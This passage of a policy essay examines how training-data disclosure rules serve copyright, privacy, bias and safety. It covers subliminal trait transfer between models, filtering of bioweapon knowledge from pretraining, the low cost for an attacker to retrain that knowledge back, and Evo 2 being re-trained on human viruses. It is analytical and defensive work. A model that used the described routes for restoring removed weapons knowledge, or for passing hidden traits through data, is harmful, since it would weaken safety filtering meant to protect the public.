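Even the full dataset might not reveal what a model learned from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate only sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. This worked only when both models had started from the same base model, or nearly the same one, but developers often train new models on the output of closely related ones.

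### Removing dangerous biology

The best argument for recording training data for safety reasons is that developers can make a model less dangerous by removing material from that data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without making them worse at anything else the researchers tested. The effect withstood later training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than when developers tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

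An attacker could overcome that resistance with little computing power. By the usual rule of thumb, training such a model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly $10 at Heim and Koessler's rental price. Collecting the text would be harder.

Anthropic reported a smaller effect in August 2025. Filtering lowered a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons. They estimated that filtering made training on medicine 7,000 times less efficient for their largest models, and the effect grew with model size. But all these models were small by commercial standards.

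Filtering training data works only while dangerous knowledge comes from documents that a developer can recognise. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing facts when they were in the prompt, so a filtered model that can search the web may not be much safer. A developer might also accidentally restore the knowledge by training a filtered model on an unfiltered model's answers. A model that reasons well might also work out some of what is missing, but experiments on small models can't test this.

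The EU form wouldn't reveal a filter that removes dangerous but legal material, such as some virology papers, because providers only have to describe how they remove illegal content. The details of the filter also shouldn't be public, because attackers could use a list of excluded papers to find dangerous information. A copyright record has to be public to be useful, but developers should probably give filtering records to a government agency in confidence.

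### The lower threshold for biological models

President Biden's 2023 executive order used training data to set its reporting threshold, which was 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The threshold was lower for biological models because they need much less compute than chatbots and because of fears that someone could use them to design a dangerous virus.

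Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in February 2025, shows how the threshold would have worked. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 22 times the biological threshold and about a fiftieth of the general one, but President Trump had revoked the order a month before the release. The EU's rules for general-purpose models also start at 10^23, but they are meant for models that generate language, images or video, so they would not normally cover a DNA model.

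The threshold applied only to models trained mostly on biological data. A developer that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 5 trillion of DNA would have faced the general threshold instead, even though the model was trained on more than half as much DNA as Evo 2. A rule that counted only the compute spent on biological data would avoid this problem, but it would still miss a general model that learned biology from textbooks.

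The Arc Institute had left the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data. Later in 2025, Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people, and it recovered some ability to predict how such viruses behave. A record of Evo 2's original training data would therefore describe the version the institute published, but not those that other people have made from it.

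### Which purposes would survive

| Purpose | Technical premise | If models learn mainly from other models and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The developer tracked what it copied | Past copying still matters, but indirect use is hard to trace |
| Privacy | The developer knows whose data it collected | Still works, and matters more if models learn from users |
| Bias | The mix of sources predicts how a model treats people | Gradually becomes unreliable |
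| Safety | Dangerous abilities come from recognisable sources | Mostly fails |

If a company copied a novel in 2024, the author's claim remains even if the company's 2028 model learns without books. If a future system needed far less data and its developer copied nothing, a blank copyright record would be correct. By contrast, a compute threshold that covered no models would fail, because the danger it was meant to address would still exist.

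A list of training sources becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities as more of its skill comes from practice, because the list leaves out more and readers can't tell how much is missing. Tests of the finished model can replace the list for checking bias and safety, though they have all the difficulties of capability testing, but no test can reliably show everything a developer copied.

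The European Commission could fix its form quite easily, because it can revise the form without amending the act. It could ask what share of the training came from each kind of source and add a section for practice environments. Open Future had wanted precise figures on size and composition from the start (*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*), but the Commission chose broad ranges, partly to protect trade secrets. The Commission has already made some allowance for models that keep learning by requiring providers to update a summary every six months if new training data makes it out of date, or sooner if the change is significant.

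California's list of twelve topics is open-ended. Developers' disclosures must include "but not be limited to" those topics, so the state could argue that they must already cover reinforcement learning. But xAI is challenging the act in court, arguing that it is too vague, compels speech and takes trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the act, though Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not rule it constitutional. When an appeals court heard the case on 18 November, one judge asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. If it limits California to the twelve topics, the state will need a new statute before it can require developers to describe reinforcement learning.
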